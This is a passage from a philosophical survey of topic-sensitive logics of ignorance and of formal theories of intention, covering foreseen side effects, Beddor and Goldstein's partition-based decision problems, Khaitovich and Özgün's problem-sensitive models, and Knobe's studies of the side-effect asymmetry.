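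This failure does little to avoid omniscience, because all three ordinary logics satisfy the entailment principle when A is true (assuming, for ignorance whether, that the actual world is accessible from itself). Suppose A is true, A entails B, and Anna is not ignorant whether A. Then A is true at every world accessible to her, and so is B, so she is not ignorant whether B. The argument for unknown truth is the same. For disbelieving ignorance, if A is true and Anna is not disbelievingly ignorant of it, there is another accessible world where A is true. B is also true there, so she is not disbelievingly ignorant of B. An agent in these logics who knows the axioms of a system is still not ignorant of any of its theorems.

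The principle about logical truths fails for ordinary disbelieving ignorance, but this is another artefact. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* proves the failure with a model that contains one world and no accessible worlds. "It is raining or it is not" is true at that world and trivially false at every other accessible world, since there aren't any, so the agent is disbelievingly ignorant of it. If we required at least one other accessible world, the logical truth would be true there, and nobody could be disbelievingly ignorant of it.

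The same applies to HDI. Lack of grasp never makes anyone disbelievingly ignorant, so adding topics can't produce new examples of disbelieving ignorance of a logical truth. But in HIW and HIU, the topic condition does cause the new failures. William, for example, is ignorant of "q or not q" because he can't think about nuclear war.

So only five of the nine failures in the lower half of the table are due to topics: the failure for logical truths in HIW and HIU, and the failure of equivalence in all three systems. Topics also limit the entailment principle for truths. For example, William can know that England can avoid war with France and be ignorant whether it can avoid nuclear war with France, though the first proposition entails the second.

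### Ignorance of falsehoods

In HIU a person can be ignorant that something is so even when it isn't. William doesn't grasp the topic of q, so he is ignorant that England can avoid nuclear war with France. He is also ignorant that England cannot avoid it, and even that it both can and cannot. HIU replaces factivity with a weaker axiom that applies only to topics the person grasps: if Ign-u A and GA, then A.

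Not everyone would count this as a mistake. Le Morvan and Peels discuss King Herod, who died about two thousand years before the iPhone app *Heads Up!* became the most popular paid app of 2014. Herod did not know that *Heads Up!* was the most popular, or have any knowledge of the false proposition that a weather radar app was. Defenders of the Standard View take this to show that people can be ignorant of falsehoods, and the clause in HIU gives the same result for Herod. But someone who has the concepts and wrongly thinks that the radar app was the most popular isn't ignorant, in HIU, that it was. It is hard to see why Herod should be ignorant of a falsehood if this person isn't.

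It would also be odd to call the result a logic of unknown truths. We can restore factivity by requiring A to be true in both halves of the clause:

Ign-u A is true at w if and only if A is true at w and either t(A) is not part of g or A is false at some accessible world.

This is the definition "A, and not KA" with topic-sensitive knowledge. It still separates p from "p and D", since both are true and William grasps only the topic of p. Herod would be ignorant that *Heads Up!* came first, but not ignorant that the radar app did. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* notes that a factive version is possible but leaves it for future work.

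HIW avoids the problem because ignorance whether something is true is not factive. It groups Herod with a juror who has heard all the evidence and can't decide, but its language can express the difference between them. "Ign-w Ā" expresses Herod's kind of ignorance, while the juror satisfies "Ign-w A, and not Ign-w Ā".

### Ignorance of one's own ignorance

In all three systems, operators add nothing to the topic of a sentence, so "William is ignorant whether q" has the same topic as q. Since William doesn't grasp that topic, in HIW he is also ignorant whether he is ignorant whether q, and so on without end.

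In the ordinary logic this isn't automatic. Zoe doesn't know whether there is a dog in her yard, but she knows that she doesn't know, because she is ignorant of it at both worlds accessible to her. If she had never heard of dogs, HIW would imply that she was also ignorant of her own ignorance. This is reasonable in this case, because she could hardly know that she was ignorant about dogs without being able to think about them.

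There is also a general argument that nobody can know that they are ignorant of their own ignorance. *Ignorance of ignorance* (2018) proves this under assumptions that include the principle that anyone who knows something knows that they know it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose that Zoe is ignorant whether she is ignorant whether A.
2. Then she is ignorant whether A. If she knew whether A, she would know that she knew, and so would not be ignorant about her own ignorance.
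3. So she is ignorant whether A and does not know that she is.
4. If she knew all this, she would know that she was ignorant whether A, and she would also know that she did not know it. The second would make the first false, which is impossible.

HIW reaches the same conclusion about topics a person doesn't grasp, without any assumption about knowing that one knows.

The difficulty is with topics the person does grasp. A two-year-old may understand what a hen is and have no concept of ignorance, yet HIW counts the child as grasping the topic of "I am ignorant whether I am ignorant whether there is a hen". William's position is also less hopeless than the model suggests. He could have reasoned that future armies would have weapons he had never imagined, and that he was ignorant about the wars they would fight. HIW can't express this general knowledge of his own ignorance because it can't state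 that there is some topic a person doesn't grasp.

The axiom "If GA, then □GA" also has odd consequences. Each model has one g for all its worlds, so whatever a person grasps at one world, they grasp at every world. Together with the standard logic of □, the axiom implies that if William doesn't grasp the topic of nuclear war, he doesn't grasp it at any world in the model. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* suggests reading □ as "it is knowable a priori that", but nobody can work out by reasoning alone that a seventeenth-century king lacked a certain concept. The model also can't represent a person who is unsure what somebody else grasps. Letting g vary from world to world would address both points, but it would require changing the axioms.

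### Necessary truths that a person understands

An agent who grasps the topics of two necessarily equivalent sentences is ignorant of both or of neither, just as two-component semantics implies for belief. So the pupil who has measured the triangle's sides is not ignorant of whether its angles are equal, if she understands what angles are.

Mathematicians understood Fermat's Last Theorem for centuries before anyone proved it. The theorem is true at every possible world, so it has the same truth value at all accessible worlds, and only a failure to grasp it could make these mathematicians ignorant whether it was true. Since they did grasp it, HIW implies that they were not ignorant, as does HIU. The valid formula with twenty sentence letters raises an equally serious problem. By the rule for theorems, anyone who grasps the topics of the letters is not ignorant whether the formula is true,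 even if they have never started on its truth table.

HDI has a similar problem with people who reject a necessary truth. Hobbes thought he had squared the circle, so he disbelieved the truth that nobody can, which seems a clear example of disbelieving ignorance. But that truth holds at every possible world, so in HDI Hobbes is disbelievingly ignorant of it only if no world other than the actual one is accessible to him. In that case, he would also be disbelievingly ignorant of every other truth whose topic he grasped, including that he was English.

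These logics therefore capture ignorance that comes from lacking a concept, but not ignorance that comes from the difficulty of the reasoning. To capture the second kind, one could add impossible worlds where Fermat's theorem is false, or where somebody squares the circle, and let some of them be accessible. The mathematicians would then be ignorant whether the theorem was true, and Hobbes could be disbelievingly ignorant. But the restricted rule for equivalents would no longer hold without further conditions, since two equivalent sentences could differ in truth value at an accessible impossible world.

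## Intended ends and foreseen side effects

An ideal reasoner with every concept would know all the consequences of what she knew, but she still wouldn't intend all the consequences of what she intended. For example, if she intends to have a tooth filled and knows that the filling will hurt, she foresees the pain without intending it.

This example comes from *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990), which formalises a theory by the philosopher Michael Bratman. Bratman (1987) characterised intentions by their role in planning. People who intend something look for ways to bring it about, avoid plans that would get in the way, and check whether they are succeeding. The patient does all of this for the filling. She makes an appointment, turns down a meeting at the same time, and goes back if the filling falls out. But she does nothing to make sure that it hurts, and she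 would accept a better anaesthetic if the dentist offered one.

A theory of intention faces the problem of side effects if it implies that agents intend every consequence, or every equivalent, of what they intend. This is the counterpart of logical omniscience for belief, but it is harder to excuse. A defender of Hintikka's clause for belief can say that it describes an ideal reasoner, or what people are committed to. Khaitovich and Özgün hold that closure principles for intention are indefensible even as idealisations, a point they credit to Konolige and Pollack's *A Representationalist Theory of Intention* (1993). The patient has not overlooked anything by not intending the side effects of her filling. Better reasoning would let her foresee more of them, but it would give her no reason to intend them.

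### Missing concepts and lack of control

Intention sometimes fails to be closed for the same reasons as belief. Khaitovich and Özgün's example is a person who intends to keep to a vegan diet but doesn't intend to avoid cysteine, because they don't know what it is or that it comes from animal products. Similarly, William III could intend to avoid war with France without intending to avoid nuclear war.

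Other failures don't involve ignorance. In Beddor and Goldstein's *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention* (2023), the police intend to arrest whoever committed a murder. They know they can't do this unless there was a murder, but they don't intend there to have been one. Likewise, John can intend to die an honourable death without intending to be mortal. The explanation is the control constraint, the principle that one can intend only what one believes to be under one's control.

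People can desire an outcome without thinking they can bring it about. Malle and Knobe (2001) quote Aristotle's remark that people may wish for a particular athlete to win, but choose only what they think they can achieve themselves.

It is less clear that the control constraint explains the dentist case. The patient could avoid the pain by cancelling her appointment, so in one sense she can control it. Khaitovich and Özgün attribute such cases to the control constraint, but this requires a narrower notion of control. Beddor and Goldstein treat these cases separately, and count even a hangover as something the drinker can control.

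### Means and side effects

Carol intends to get drunk. She believes that she can't do so without buying alcohol, and that it will give her a hangover. It would be irrational of her to intend to get drunk and not intend to buy alcohol, but she can perfectly well not intend the hangover. (Intending to do something counts here as intending a proposition, so Carol intends to drink if and only if she intends that she drinks.)

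Under the first requirement, which Beddor and Goldstein call means-ends coherence, it is irrational for an agent to intend p without intending q if the agent is certain that q is a necessary means to p. They restrict "means" to actions the agent believes are under their control. Otherwise anyone who intended to run a marathon would have to intend that oxygenated blood enter their heart.

In the standard example from ethics, a pilot bombs a munitions factory to reduce the enemy's supplies. The pilot knows that the bomb will kill all the civilians nearby, and regrets their deaths. Many people judge that the pilot doesn't intend to kill them. According to the doctrine of double effect, this makes an important moral difference between the pilot and a terrorist who drops the same bomb in order to kill the civilians.

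A logical theory can't distinguish means from side effects by possible worlds alone. In every world compatible with Carol's beliefs where she drinks, she has bought alcohol and has a hangover.

### A dilemma for Hintikka's clause

The conative alternatives of an agent are the possible worlds in which the agent's intentions are carried out. Writing Int for "the agent intends that", the counterpart of Hintikka's clause is:

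Int A is true at w if and only if A is true at every conative alternative at w.

This makes intention closed under entailment, so the police intend there to have been a murder. The clause does not yet connect Carol's intentions with her beliefs. One way to connect them is to require that all her conative alternatives be compatible with what she believes, which Beddor and Goldstein call belief containment. A weaker requirement is belief overlap, on which at least one conative alternative must be compatible with her beliefs. Five worlds are enough to show the effect of each:

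| World | Does Carol buy alcohol? | Does she drink? | Does she have a hangover? | Compatible with her beliefs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| w2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| w3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| w4 | yes | no | no | yes |
| w5 | no | no | no | yes |

Carol intends to drink, so her conative alternatives must be among w1, w2 and w3. Under containment, only w1 is left. She buys alcohol at w1, so she counts as intending to buy it, which is the right result. But she also has a hangover there, so she counts as intending the hangover. Worse, she counts as intending everything she believes, including that the Western Roman Empire fell in 476.

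Under overlap, her conative alternatives could be w1 and w2. She would then correctly count as intending to buy alcohol and to drink, but not as intending the hangover. But her alternatives could equally be w1 and w3, and then she would intend to drink and to have a hangover but wouldn't intend to buy alcohol. So overlap can't allow for unintended side effects without also allowing for unintended means.

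Computer scientists faced a similar choice when they designed logics for artificial agents. Rao and Georgeff (1991) point out in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* that Cohen and Levesque adopted containment for goals, so an agent in their theory has everything she believes as a goal. Cohen and Levesque defined intentions as goals to which the agent is committed over time. The patient has pain as a goal but doesn't intend it, because she would drop the goal if she came to believe that fillings were painless. This definition doesn't rule out intending the pain for a patient who will always believe that fillings hurt, and Rao and Georgeff insist that even she need not intend it.

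In Rao and Georgeff's own logic, each world is a tree whose branches are possible futures. For every world compatible with the agent's beliefs, there must be an intention world that keeps some of its branches, but there can also be intention worlds that correspond to nothing she believes possible. If one of these extra worlds contains a painless filling, she doesn't intend the pain. But an extra world could also have her tooth filled without a visit to the dentist, and then she wouldn't intend the visit either. Intentions are still closed under entailment, so this logic doesn't help with the police example.

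Many theories of desire reject closure under entailment, but Beddor and Goldstein argue that one of them, the linguist Irene Heim's, can't be extended to intention as she suggested. On Heim's analysis, to want something is roughly to believe that things would be better with it than without it. Nicholas can therefore want a free trip on a private jet without wanting a trip on a private jet, because he would probably have to pay for one. But if he intends to take a free trip on a private jet, he does intend to take a trip on one. The extension also violates means-ends coherence. Suppose Barry intends to cook a feast, for which he must buy groceries, but he may ruin the meal. He might be worse off buying groceries than not buying them, and the analysis would then imply that he doesn't intend to buy any.

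### Intentions as answers to "What to do?"

Beddor and Goldstein keep Hintikka's clause and belief containment, and add a condition. Their idea is that intentions settle the question of what to do. They represent this question by a decision problem, which divides a range of possible worlds into cells, one for each option the agent is considering. If Barry is choosing between hamburgers, halibut and risotto, each dish has its own cell. A proposition is defined on the decision problem if, within that range of worlds, it consists of whole cells. "Barry cooks hamburgers or risotto" is defined because it consists of two cells. "Barry's neighbour cooks halibut" is not defined, because it is true at some worlds in each cell and false at others. The clause becomes:

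Int A is true at w if and only if A is true at every conative alternative at w and A is defined on the agent's decision problem at w.

Intention is now closed under entailment only when the consequence is also defined. Two constraints determine which propositions can be defined:

- Control constraint: something is an option in the decision problem only if the agent believes that it might be under their control.
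- Causal constraint: if p is defined and the agent believes that q is a necessary means to p, then q is defined too.

Beddor and Goldstein derive both constraints from the nature of deliberation. The police can't sensibly deliberate about whether there should have been a murder. Anyone who is seriously considering whether to drink, and believes that drinking requires buying alcohol, has reason to consider whether to buy it. William III could not deliberate about nuclear war, since he had no concept of it.

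Carol's decision problem has four cells. She can buy and drink (w1 and w2), drink without buying (w3), buy without drinking (w4), or do neither (w5). By containment, her only conative alternative is still w1.

| Proposition | Where is it true? | Does it consist of whole cells? | Is it true at w1? | Does Carol intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carol drinks | w1, w2, w3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Carol buys alcohol | w1, w2, w4 | yes | yes | yes |
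| Carol has a hangover | w1, w3 | no | yes | no |

"Carol has a hangover" is undefined because w1 and w2 are in the same cell and she has a hangover at only one of them. If Carol's decision problem had only two cells, for drinking and not drinking, "Carol buys alcohol" would also be undefined, but the causal constraint rules this out.

The solution depends on including w2, where Carol drinks and wakes up feeling fine, even though she is sure this won't happen. Beddor and Goldstein leave open which worlds a decision problem should cover, and mention those compatible with the agent's beliefs as one option, but that option would bring the problem back. If we removed w2 and w3, the cell where Carol buys and drinks would contain only w1, which would also be the only world left where she has a hangover. The hangover would then be defined, and she would intend it. Everything she believed would be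 defined too, since it would be true in every cell. The decision problem therefore has to include some worlds the agent has ruled out.

Beddor and Goldstein argue that there is a causal constraint for means but not for effects because people can seriously consider only a few things at once and have to prioritise. Thinking about whether to buy alcohol makes Carol more likely to succeed in drinking, whereas thinking about the hangover does not. This explains why she can ignore the hangover without failing in her aim, but it doesn't show that ignoring it would be wise. Many people do think about the side effects of their actions before acting.

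### From a conjunction to its parts

The theory so far blocks some inferences that ought to hold. Suppose Ana intends to ski at both Zermatt and Chamonix this winter. It would be very strange to add that she doesn't intend to ski at Chamonix. Yet her decision problem might have just two cells, one where she skis at both resorts and one where she doesn't ski at both. "Ana skis at both" is defined, but "Ana skis at Chamonix" is not, because the second cell contains some worlds where she skis only at Chamonix and others where she skis at neither.

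Beddor and Goldstein solve this with subject matters, or topics, which they follow Lewis in modeling as divisions of the possible worlds into groups. The subject matter of an atomic sentence divides the worlds into those where the sentence is true and those where it is false. As in two-component semantics, negating a sentence doesn't change its subject matter, while joining two sentences with "and" or "or" combines their subject matters. Two worlds are in the same group under the combined subject matter if and only if they are in the same group under each of the two original subject matters.

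Beddor and Goldstein add that a sentence is defined only if every group in its subject matter consists of whole cells of the decision problem. The subject matter of "Ana skis at Zermatt and Chamonix" has four groups: both resorts, only Zermatt, only Chamonix, and neither. The two-cell decision problem is too coarse for this sentence, so Ana can't intend to ski at both resorts while facing it. Suppose instead that she faces a problem that separates all four groups, and she intends to ski at both resorts. "Ana skis at Chamonix" is then defined too, and it is true wherever she skis at both, so she also intends to ski at Chamonix. By the same reasoning, she intends to ski at one resort or the other.

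The new definition also fixes a fault in the old one. "Either it is raining or it is not" is true in every cell of every decision problem, so under the old definition it was always defined and everyone intended it. Under the new definition, it is defined only if the decision problem separates rain from dry weather. Hardly anyone deliberates about whether it should rain, so hardly anyone intends this proposition.

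Some intuitive inferences remain invalid. The theory doesn't require that Ana intend to buy a mammal if she intends to buy a dog, because "Ana buys a mammal" is not a part of "Ana buys a dog" in the way that a conjunct is part of a conjunction. Beddor and Goldstein defend this result with a case in which Ana buys a beagle and learns the same evening that biologists have reclassified dogs as furry birds. It isn't obvious that this frustrates any intention she had in the morning. For readers who disagree, they suggest requiring that any decision problem about buying a dog also cover buying a mammal.

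### Do intentions add up?

The principle of agglomeration says that a rational agent who intends A and intends B also intends "A and B". It holds in Beddor and Goldstein's theory because if A and B are true at all the conative alternatives, so is their conjunction. Also, if a decision problem is fine enough for the subject matters of A and B, it is fine enough for their combination. Beddor and Goldstein give each agent a single decision problem covering everything under consideration, such as tonight's dinner together with tomorrow's lunch, because with a separate problem for each intention, "A and B" might not be defined on any of them.

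There is a good practical reason to want this principle. If Ana intended to ski at Zermatt and intended to ski at Chamonix, but did not intend to do both, she would have no reason to check that she had enough time and money for both trips.

Suppose Ana intends to ski at each of fifteen resorts. She knows she usually plans too much for one season and ends up exhausted and broke. Goldstein argued in an earlier paper (2016) that she could then intend to ski at each resort without intending to ski at all fifteen. The case resembles the preface paradox, in which an author believes every sentence in a book and still expects the book to contain an error. Someone who is 95% confident of each of fifteen independent claims should be only about 46% confident that they are all true. Goldstein proposed that intentions also come in degrees, and that to intend something is to intend it to a high enough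 degree. One could combine this proposal with decision problems, but agglomeration would fail.

On Beddor and Goldstein's theory, what Ana can rationally intend depends on how pessimistic she is. If she merely doubts that she will ski at all fifteen resorts, some worlds compatible with her beliefs are worlds where she does, and these can be her conative alternatives. She then intends to ski at all fifteen while thinking it unlikely. If she is certain that she will fail, she can't rationally intend to ski at each resort, because no world compatible with her beliefs is one where she succeeds. That seems right if she is committed to fifteen trips, but too strict if she is only prepared to book each one in turn and see how far she gets.

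Khaitovich and Özgün accept agglomeration but mention another objection to it, due to Steven Sverdlik. If agglomeration is unrestricted, agents are under pressure to have one enormous compound intention that guides everything they do. It is hard to believe that people consult such an intention. But perhaps having it is just having the separate intentions and keeping them compatible, much as knowing the parts of a conjunction together might be enough for knowing the whole.

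### Thinking about the hangover

Carol had not considered the hangover when she made up her mind. A more reflective drinker considers it, hesitates, and decides to drink anyway. If a decision problem consisted of the most specific courses of action she was considering, hers would have two cells, one where she buys, drinks and has a hangover, and one where she does none of these. "I have a hangover" is exactly the first cell, so it is defined, and she intends it. Beddor and Goldstein reject this result, finding it no more natural to say that the reflective drinker intends the hangover than to say that Carol does.

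They propose to construct the decision problem in a different way:

1. List everything she is considering: buying or not buying, drinking or not drinking, having a hangover or not having one.
2. Keep only what she believes will help to cause the satisfaction of her desires, all things considered. She wants to drink more than she wants to avoid a hangover, so drinking stays on the list, and buying stays because it leads to drinking. The hangover is an effect of getting what she wants and does nothing to bring it about, so it drops out.
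3. Put two worlds in the same cell if and only if they agree about everything left on the list.

This gives the same four cells as before, and the hangover is undefined again. But the second step now provides most of the explanation. It distinguishes what she intends from what she only foresees by whether she expects it to help satisfy her desires, and the partition just records the result. Beddor and Goldstein accept that this distinction is controversial. They offer the procedure as a "proof of concept" and allow that other accounts of the distinction could take its place.

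The reflective carouser is a problem for anyone who thinks that people intend whatever they decide on, because she seems to have considered the evening and the hangover together and chosen both over staying sober. Peet (2023), in *Contrastive Intentions*, responds to known side effects by changing the form of intention, so that one always intends to do one thing rather than another. It can seem wrong to say that a person intends a side effect, but acceptable to say that they intend it rather than something else. For instance, it sounds wrong to say that the dental patient intends to suffer, but less wrong to say that she intends to suffer for an hour rather than lose her tooth.

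### "Intentionally" and "intended"

The examples so far rest on philosophers' judgements about what people intend. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, asked 78 people in a Manhattan park about side effects, randomly dividing them into two groups. One group read a story about a company chairman who hears that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and the environment is harmed. The other group read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

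Most people who read the first version (82%) said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read the second said that he helped it intentionally. Knobe found the same pattern with 42 people and a story about a lieutenant who cares only about capturing a hill. When the lieutenant's order put soldiers in the line of fire, 77% said he put them there intentionally, but when it took them out of danger, only 30% said he did so intentionally. Participants also assigned much blame for the bad effects (4.8 on a scale from 0 to 6) and little praise for the good ones (1.4).

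Knobe asked what the chairman did intentionally, not what he intended. Bratman's theory allows that people can bring about a side effect intentionally without intending it. So although the answers seem to count against the claim that people don't intend what they merely foresee, they are compatible with it and with the usual judgement about the dental patient.

In a later experiment, reported in *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, Knobe asked some people whether the chairman affected the environment intentionally, and others whether it was his intention to do so. The table shows how many said yes.

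| Question | Harm version | Help version |
|---|---|---|
| Did he do it intentionally? | 87% | 20% |
| Was it his intention? | 29% | 0% |

Most people who read about the harm therefore denied that the chairman intended it. The study had only 63 participants across four conditions, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference between 87% and 29% was statistically significant. The results support the distinction between intended ends and foreseen effects, provided we test it by asking about intentions.

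The philosophers Frederick Adams and Annie Steadman suggested that people say the chairman harmed the environment "intentionally" only because denying it would imply that he was not to blame. Knobe tested this without using the word "intentionally". He asked another 77 people how natural it sounded to say that the chairman harmed, or helped, the environment "in order to increase profits". The average rating was +0.6 for "harmed" and −1 for "helped", on a scale from −3 to +3. People normally use "in order to" only for intentional actions, so Knobe concluded that a wish to assign blame does not entirely explain the asymmetry.

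*Unconsidered intentional actions* assesses another explanation, proposed by Scaife and Webber, which appeals to what the chairman considered. They say that "I don't care" can mean either that he refused to think about the environment or that he thought about it and gave it very little weight. They claim that people understand the words differently in the two versions, and that people call a side effect intentional only if he weighed it against his main aim. On this account, people would presumably say that the reflective carouser gave herself a hangover intentionally, and that Carol, who never thought about it, did not. It wouldn't follow that either of them intended to have a hangover.

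## Intending one of two propositions known to be equivalent

Carol believes that she will have a hangover if and only if she drinks, and she intends to drink but not to have a hangover. The two propositions have the same truth value at every world compatible with her beliefs. At other possible worlds she drinks and wakes up feeling fine, and Beddor and Goldstein use those worlds to explain why she doesn't intend the hangover. Khaitovich and Özgün argue that an agent can intend one proposition without intending another even when the two have the same truth value at every world in the model. In their cases the agent knows that the propositions are equivalent, so ignorance can't explain the difference, although it did for William III.

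### The patient, the taxpayer and the clerk

A man with a severe dental disease will certainly lose his teeth without treatment. Treatment would reduce the chance to 50%, and he agrees to it. According to Khaitovich and Özgün, he intends to have a 50% chance of keeping his teeth, but he doesn't intend to have a 50% chance of losing them.

Their next case is set in a monarchy where everyone has to pay taxes and the monarch always spends the money on official ceremonies. A citizen who wants to avoid legal trouble intends to pay. She knows that she pays her taxes if and only if the monarch spends her taxes on ceremonies, but she doesn't intend the monarch to spend them that way.

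Khaitovich and Özgün use the control constraint to explain both cases. The patient can reduce the risk but can't remove the remaining 50%. The citizen decides whether to pay, but not what happens to the money.

In the last case, a train leaves from each of a station's two platforms every hour. Each train's number consists of its platform and its hour, so train (2;13) leaves from platform 2 at 13:00. A clerk has 48 tickets, one for each train. A customer who knows only the train's number asks for a ticket for (2;13). The clerk knows when and where this train leaves, and intends the customer to get a ticket for (2;13). But the clerk doesn't intend the customer to get a ticket for a train from platform 2, or for a train at 13:00, because the clerk isn't concerned with platforms or times. Similarly, someone can look for a particular building without minding what its street and house number are.

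The clerk controls the ticket's platform and hour as fully as its number, because any other ticket in the pile would have a different platform or a different hour. If the clerk doesn't intend the platform and hour, the explanation must be what the clerk is trying to settle, not a lack of control.

### Forty-nine cells under either description

On Beddor and Goldstein's theory, an agent can intend a sentence only if it is defined, meaning its subject matter never splits a cell of the decision problem.

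Suppose the clerk sells at most one ticket. Without this assumption the descriptions aren't equivalent, since one customer could have a ticket from platform 2 and another a ticket for 13:00. Describing the options by train number gives 49 cells, one for each ticket and one for selling nothing. Describing them by platform and hour gives 2 × 24 cells, plus one for selling nothing. These are the same 49 sets of worlds, so the partition doesn't show which description the clerk has in mind.

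| Sentence | Cells where it is true | Cells where it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The customer gets a ticket for (2;13) | 1 | 48 |
| The customer gets a ticket for a train from platform 2 | 24 | 25 |
| The customer gets a ticket for a train at 13:00 | 2 | 47 |

All three sentences are defined because none of them splits a cell. They are also true wherever the clerk's intention succeeds. So on the partition theory the clerk intends all three.

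A defender of partitions could reply that the clerk is only deciding whether to hand over the ticket the customer asked for, not choosing between 48 tickets. With just two cells, "The customer gets a ticket for a train from platform 2" is undefined, because the cell for not handing over (2;13) contains some worlds where the customer gets a different ticket from platform 2. Khaitovich and Özgün assume that the clerk considers the whole pile. They could make this more convincing by, for example, having the customer ask for whichever number the clerk likes best.

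Khaitovich and Özgün also object to how partitions represent the parts of a decision problem. The question of which platform the ticket is for has three answers: platform 1, platform 2 and no ticket. Each answer consists of whole cells of the ticket problem, so on the partition theory the platform question is automatically part of that problem. They deny this, since the clerk can intentionally settle which ticket to hand over without intentionally settling anything about platforms.

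The general difficulty concerns atomic sentences. If two of them are true at the same worlds, Beddor and Goldstein's theory gives them the same subject matter, and anyone who intends one intends the other. (Beddor and Goldstein also mention a richer account of atomic subject matters, due to Plebani and Spolaore, which might separate some of these pairs.)

Beddor and Goldstein's final theory does distinguish some logically equivalent propositions. "Carol drinks, and it is either raining or not" is logically equivalent to "Carol drinks", but the first is defined only if her decision problem distinguishes rain from dry weather. The theory therefore makes intention hyperintensional, but its distinctions are too coarse to handle the clerk example.

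### Decision problems without cells

In Khaitovich and Özgün's problem-sensitive models, decision problems are points with no internal structure, much like topics in two-component semantics. Fusion and parthood also work as they do for topics, so problem a is part of problem b if and only if a ⊕ b = b.

A solution function s gives the set of problems that each sentence partly solves. Suppose someone can reach a railway station by bus, by tram or on foot. "I take the bus or the tram" partly solves the problem of how to get there, since it rules out walking but leaves two options. For atomic sentences, the only condition on s is that whatever partly solves a problem also partly solves any problem that contains it. The rules for complex sentences are:

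- s(not A) = s(A)
- s(A or B) contains the problems that are in both s(A) and s(B)
- s(A and B) contains every fusion of a problem in s(A) with a problem in s(B)

Deciding whether to do something is the same problem as deciding whether not to do it. A conjunction partly solves a problem that we can split into one problem for each conjunct.

An agent must have at least one conative alternative. Let f(w) be the decision problem the agent faces at w. Then:

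Int A is true at w if and only if A is true at every conative alternative at w and f(w) is in s(A).

To model the clerk, let n be the problem of which train number to sell and d the problem of which platform and hour to sell.

| Sentence | Problems it partly solves | Does a clerk who faces n intend it? | Does a clerk who faces n ⊕ d intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer gets a ticket for (2;13) | n, n ⊕ d | yes | yes |
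| The customer gets a ticket for a train from platform 2 | d, n ⊕ d | no | yes |
| The customer gets a ticket for a train at 13:00 | d, n ⊕ d | no | yes |

Khaitovich and Özgün show that every decision problem still determines a partition. Two worlds belong to the same cell if and only if every sentence that partly solves the problem has the same truth value in both. The problems n and d are different but determine the same 49 cells. If one problem is part of another, its cells are made up of the other's cells. The converse can fail, as it does for n and d.

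### A countermodel with one world

Khaitovich and Özgün use a model with only one world, w, to prove that intention isn't closed under equivalence. We can read it as a model of the taxpayer. Let p be "The citizen pays her taxes" and q be "The monarch spends her taxes on ceremonies". Let a be the problem of whether to pay, b the problem of how to spend the money, and c their fusion. Neither a nor b is part of the other.

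1. Both p and q are true at w. Since w is the only world, they are true at the same worlds, so □(p if and only if q) is true.
2. Paying partly solves a and c, so s(p) = {a, c}. Spending the money on ceremonies partly solves b and c, so s(q) = {b, c}.
3. The citizen faces a, and her only conative alternative is w.
4. Since p is true at w and a is in s(p), she intends p.
5. Although q is also true at w, a is not in s(q), so she doesn't intend q.

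The same model gives a counterexample for logical equivalence. The sentence "p and (q or not q)" is logically equivalent to p. Its second half partly solves b and c, and fusing either of these with a or c always gives c. The whole sentence therefore partly solves only c. Since the citizen faces a, he or she intends p without intending "p and (q or not q)".

These results show that the logic allows unintended equivalents, but the model would be the same if p were "Carol drinks" and q were "Carol buys alcohol". Carol would then intend to drink without intending to buy alcohol, which she regards as a necessary means. Beddor and Goldstein's causal constraint rules this out. Khaitovich and Özgün's logic has no such constraint. It also has no belief operator, which they leave for future work. One could require that any problem partly solved by an end is also partly solved by its believed necessary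 means.

### Five axioms

The axioms use two abbreviations. As in the logics of ignorance, Ā is a tautology with the same atomic sentences as A, so Int Ā just means that A partly solves the agent's decision problem. The symbol ⊤ stands for a tautology that contains no atomic sentences and partly solves every problem. The five axioms for intention are:

- Int ⊤.
- If Int A, then Int Ā.
- If Int A, then not Int (not A).
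- Int A and Int B if and only if Int (A and B).
- If □(if B then A), and Int B, and Int Ā, then Int A.

According to the second axiom, people intend only what partly solves their decision problem. The third makes intentions consistent, and holds because A and "not A" can't both be true at a conative alternative. According to the fourth, which includes agglomeration, someone intends a conjunction exactly when they intend each of its parts. The last axiom is a restricted form of closure under entailment. If Ana intends B, and B necessitates A, she intends A as long as A partly solves her problem. Khaitovich and Özgün prove that these axioms, together with classical logic and the standard S5 rules for □, yield exactly the sentences that hold in all problem-sensitive models.

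Some of these axioms are hard to reconcile with the control constraint. The first implies that everyone intends ⊤, which Khaitovich and Özgün describe as the weakest intention possible. The second implies that if Carol intends to drink, she also intends that she either drinks or doesn't. She can't believe that this is under her control, since nothing she does could make it false. For the same reason, John couldn't intend to be mortal. Beddor and Goldstein's theory has a similar consequence, because "Carol drinks or she doesn't" is defined given a decision problem about drinking.

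We could rule out intentions toward necessary truths by adding that an agent can intend only what is false at some world. But then someone could intend "A and (B or not B)" without intending "B or not B", so intending a conjunction would no longer imply intending each conjunct. It may be better to accept intentions toward necessary truths as a harmless by-product of the formal system, as long as nobody takes the clause for Int to capture everything we mean by control.

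### Only atomic sentences matter

We can prove that a problem is in s(A and B) if and only if it is in s(A or B), even though the rules for "and" and "or" look different.

1. Suppose a is in s(A or B). Then it is in both s(A) and s(B). Since a ⊕ a = a, it is a fusion of a problem in s(A) with a problem in s(B), so it is in s(A and B).
2. Suppose instead that a is in s(A and B). Then a = b ⊕ c, where b is in s(A) and c is in s(B).
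3. Since b ⊕ a = b ⊕ b ⊕ c = b ⊕ c = a, b is part of a. By the same reasoning, c is part of a.
4. Whatever partly solves a problem partly solves every problem that contains it. So a is in both s(A) and s(B), and therefore in s(A or B).

Since "not" makes no difference to s, a sentence partly solves a problem if and only if each atomic sentence in it does. If two equivalent sentences contain the same atomic sentences, they partly solve the same problems and are true at the same conative alternatives, so no agent can intend one without intending the other.

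This table shows which pairs the different theories can separate.

| Pair of sentences | Partitions | Partitions with subject matters | Problem-sensitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol drinks / Carol drinks, and it is raining or it is not | no | yes | yes |
| Two atomic sentences true at the same worlds | no | no | yes |
| Carol drinks / It is not the case that Carol doesn't drink | no | no | no |

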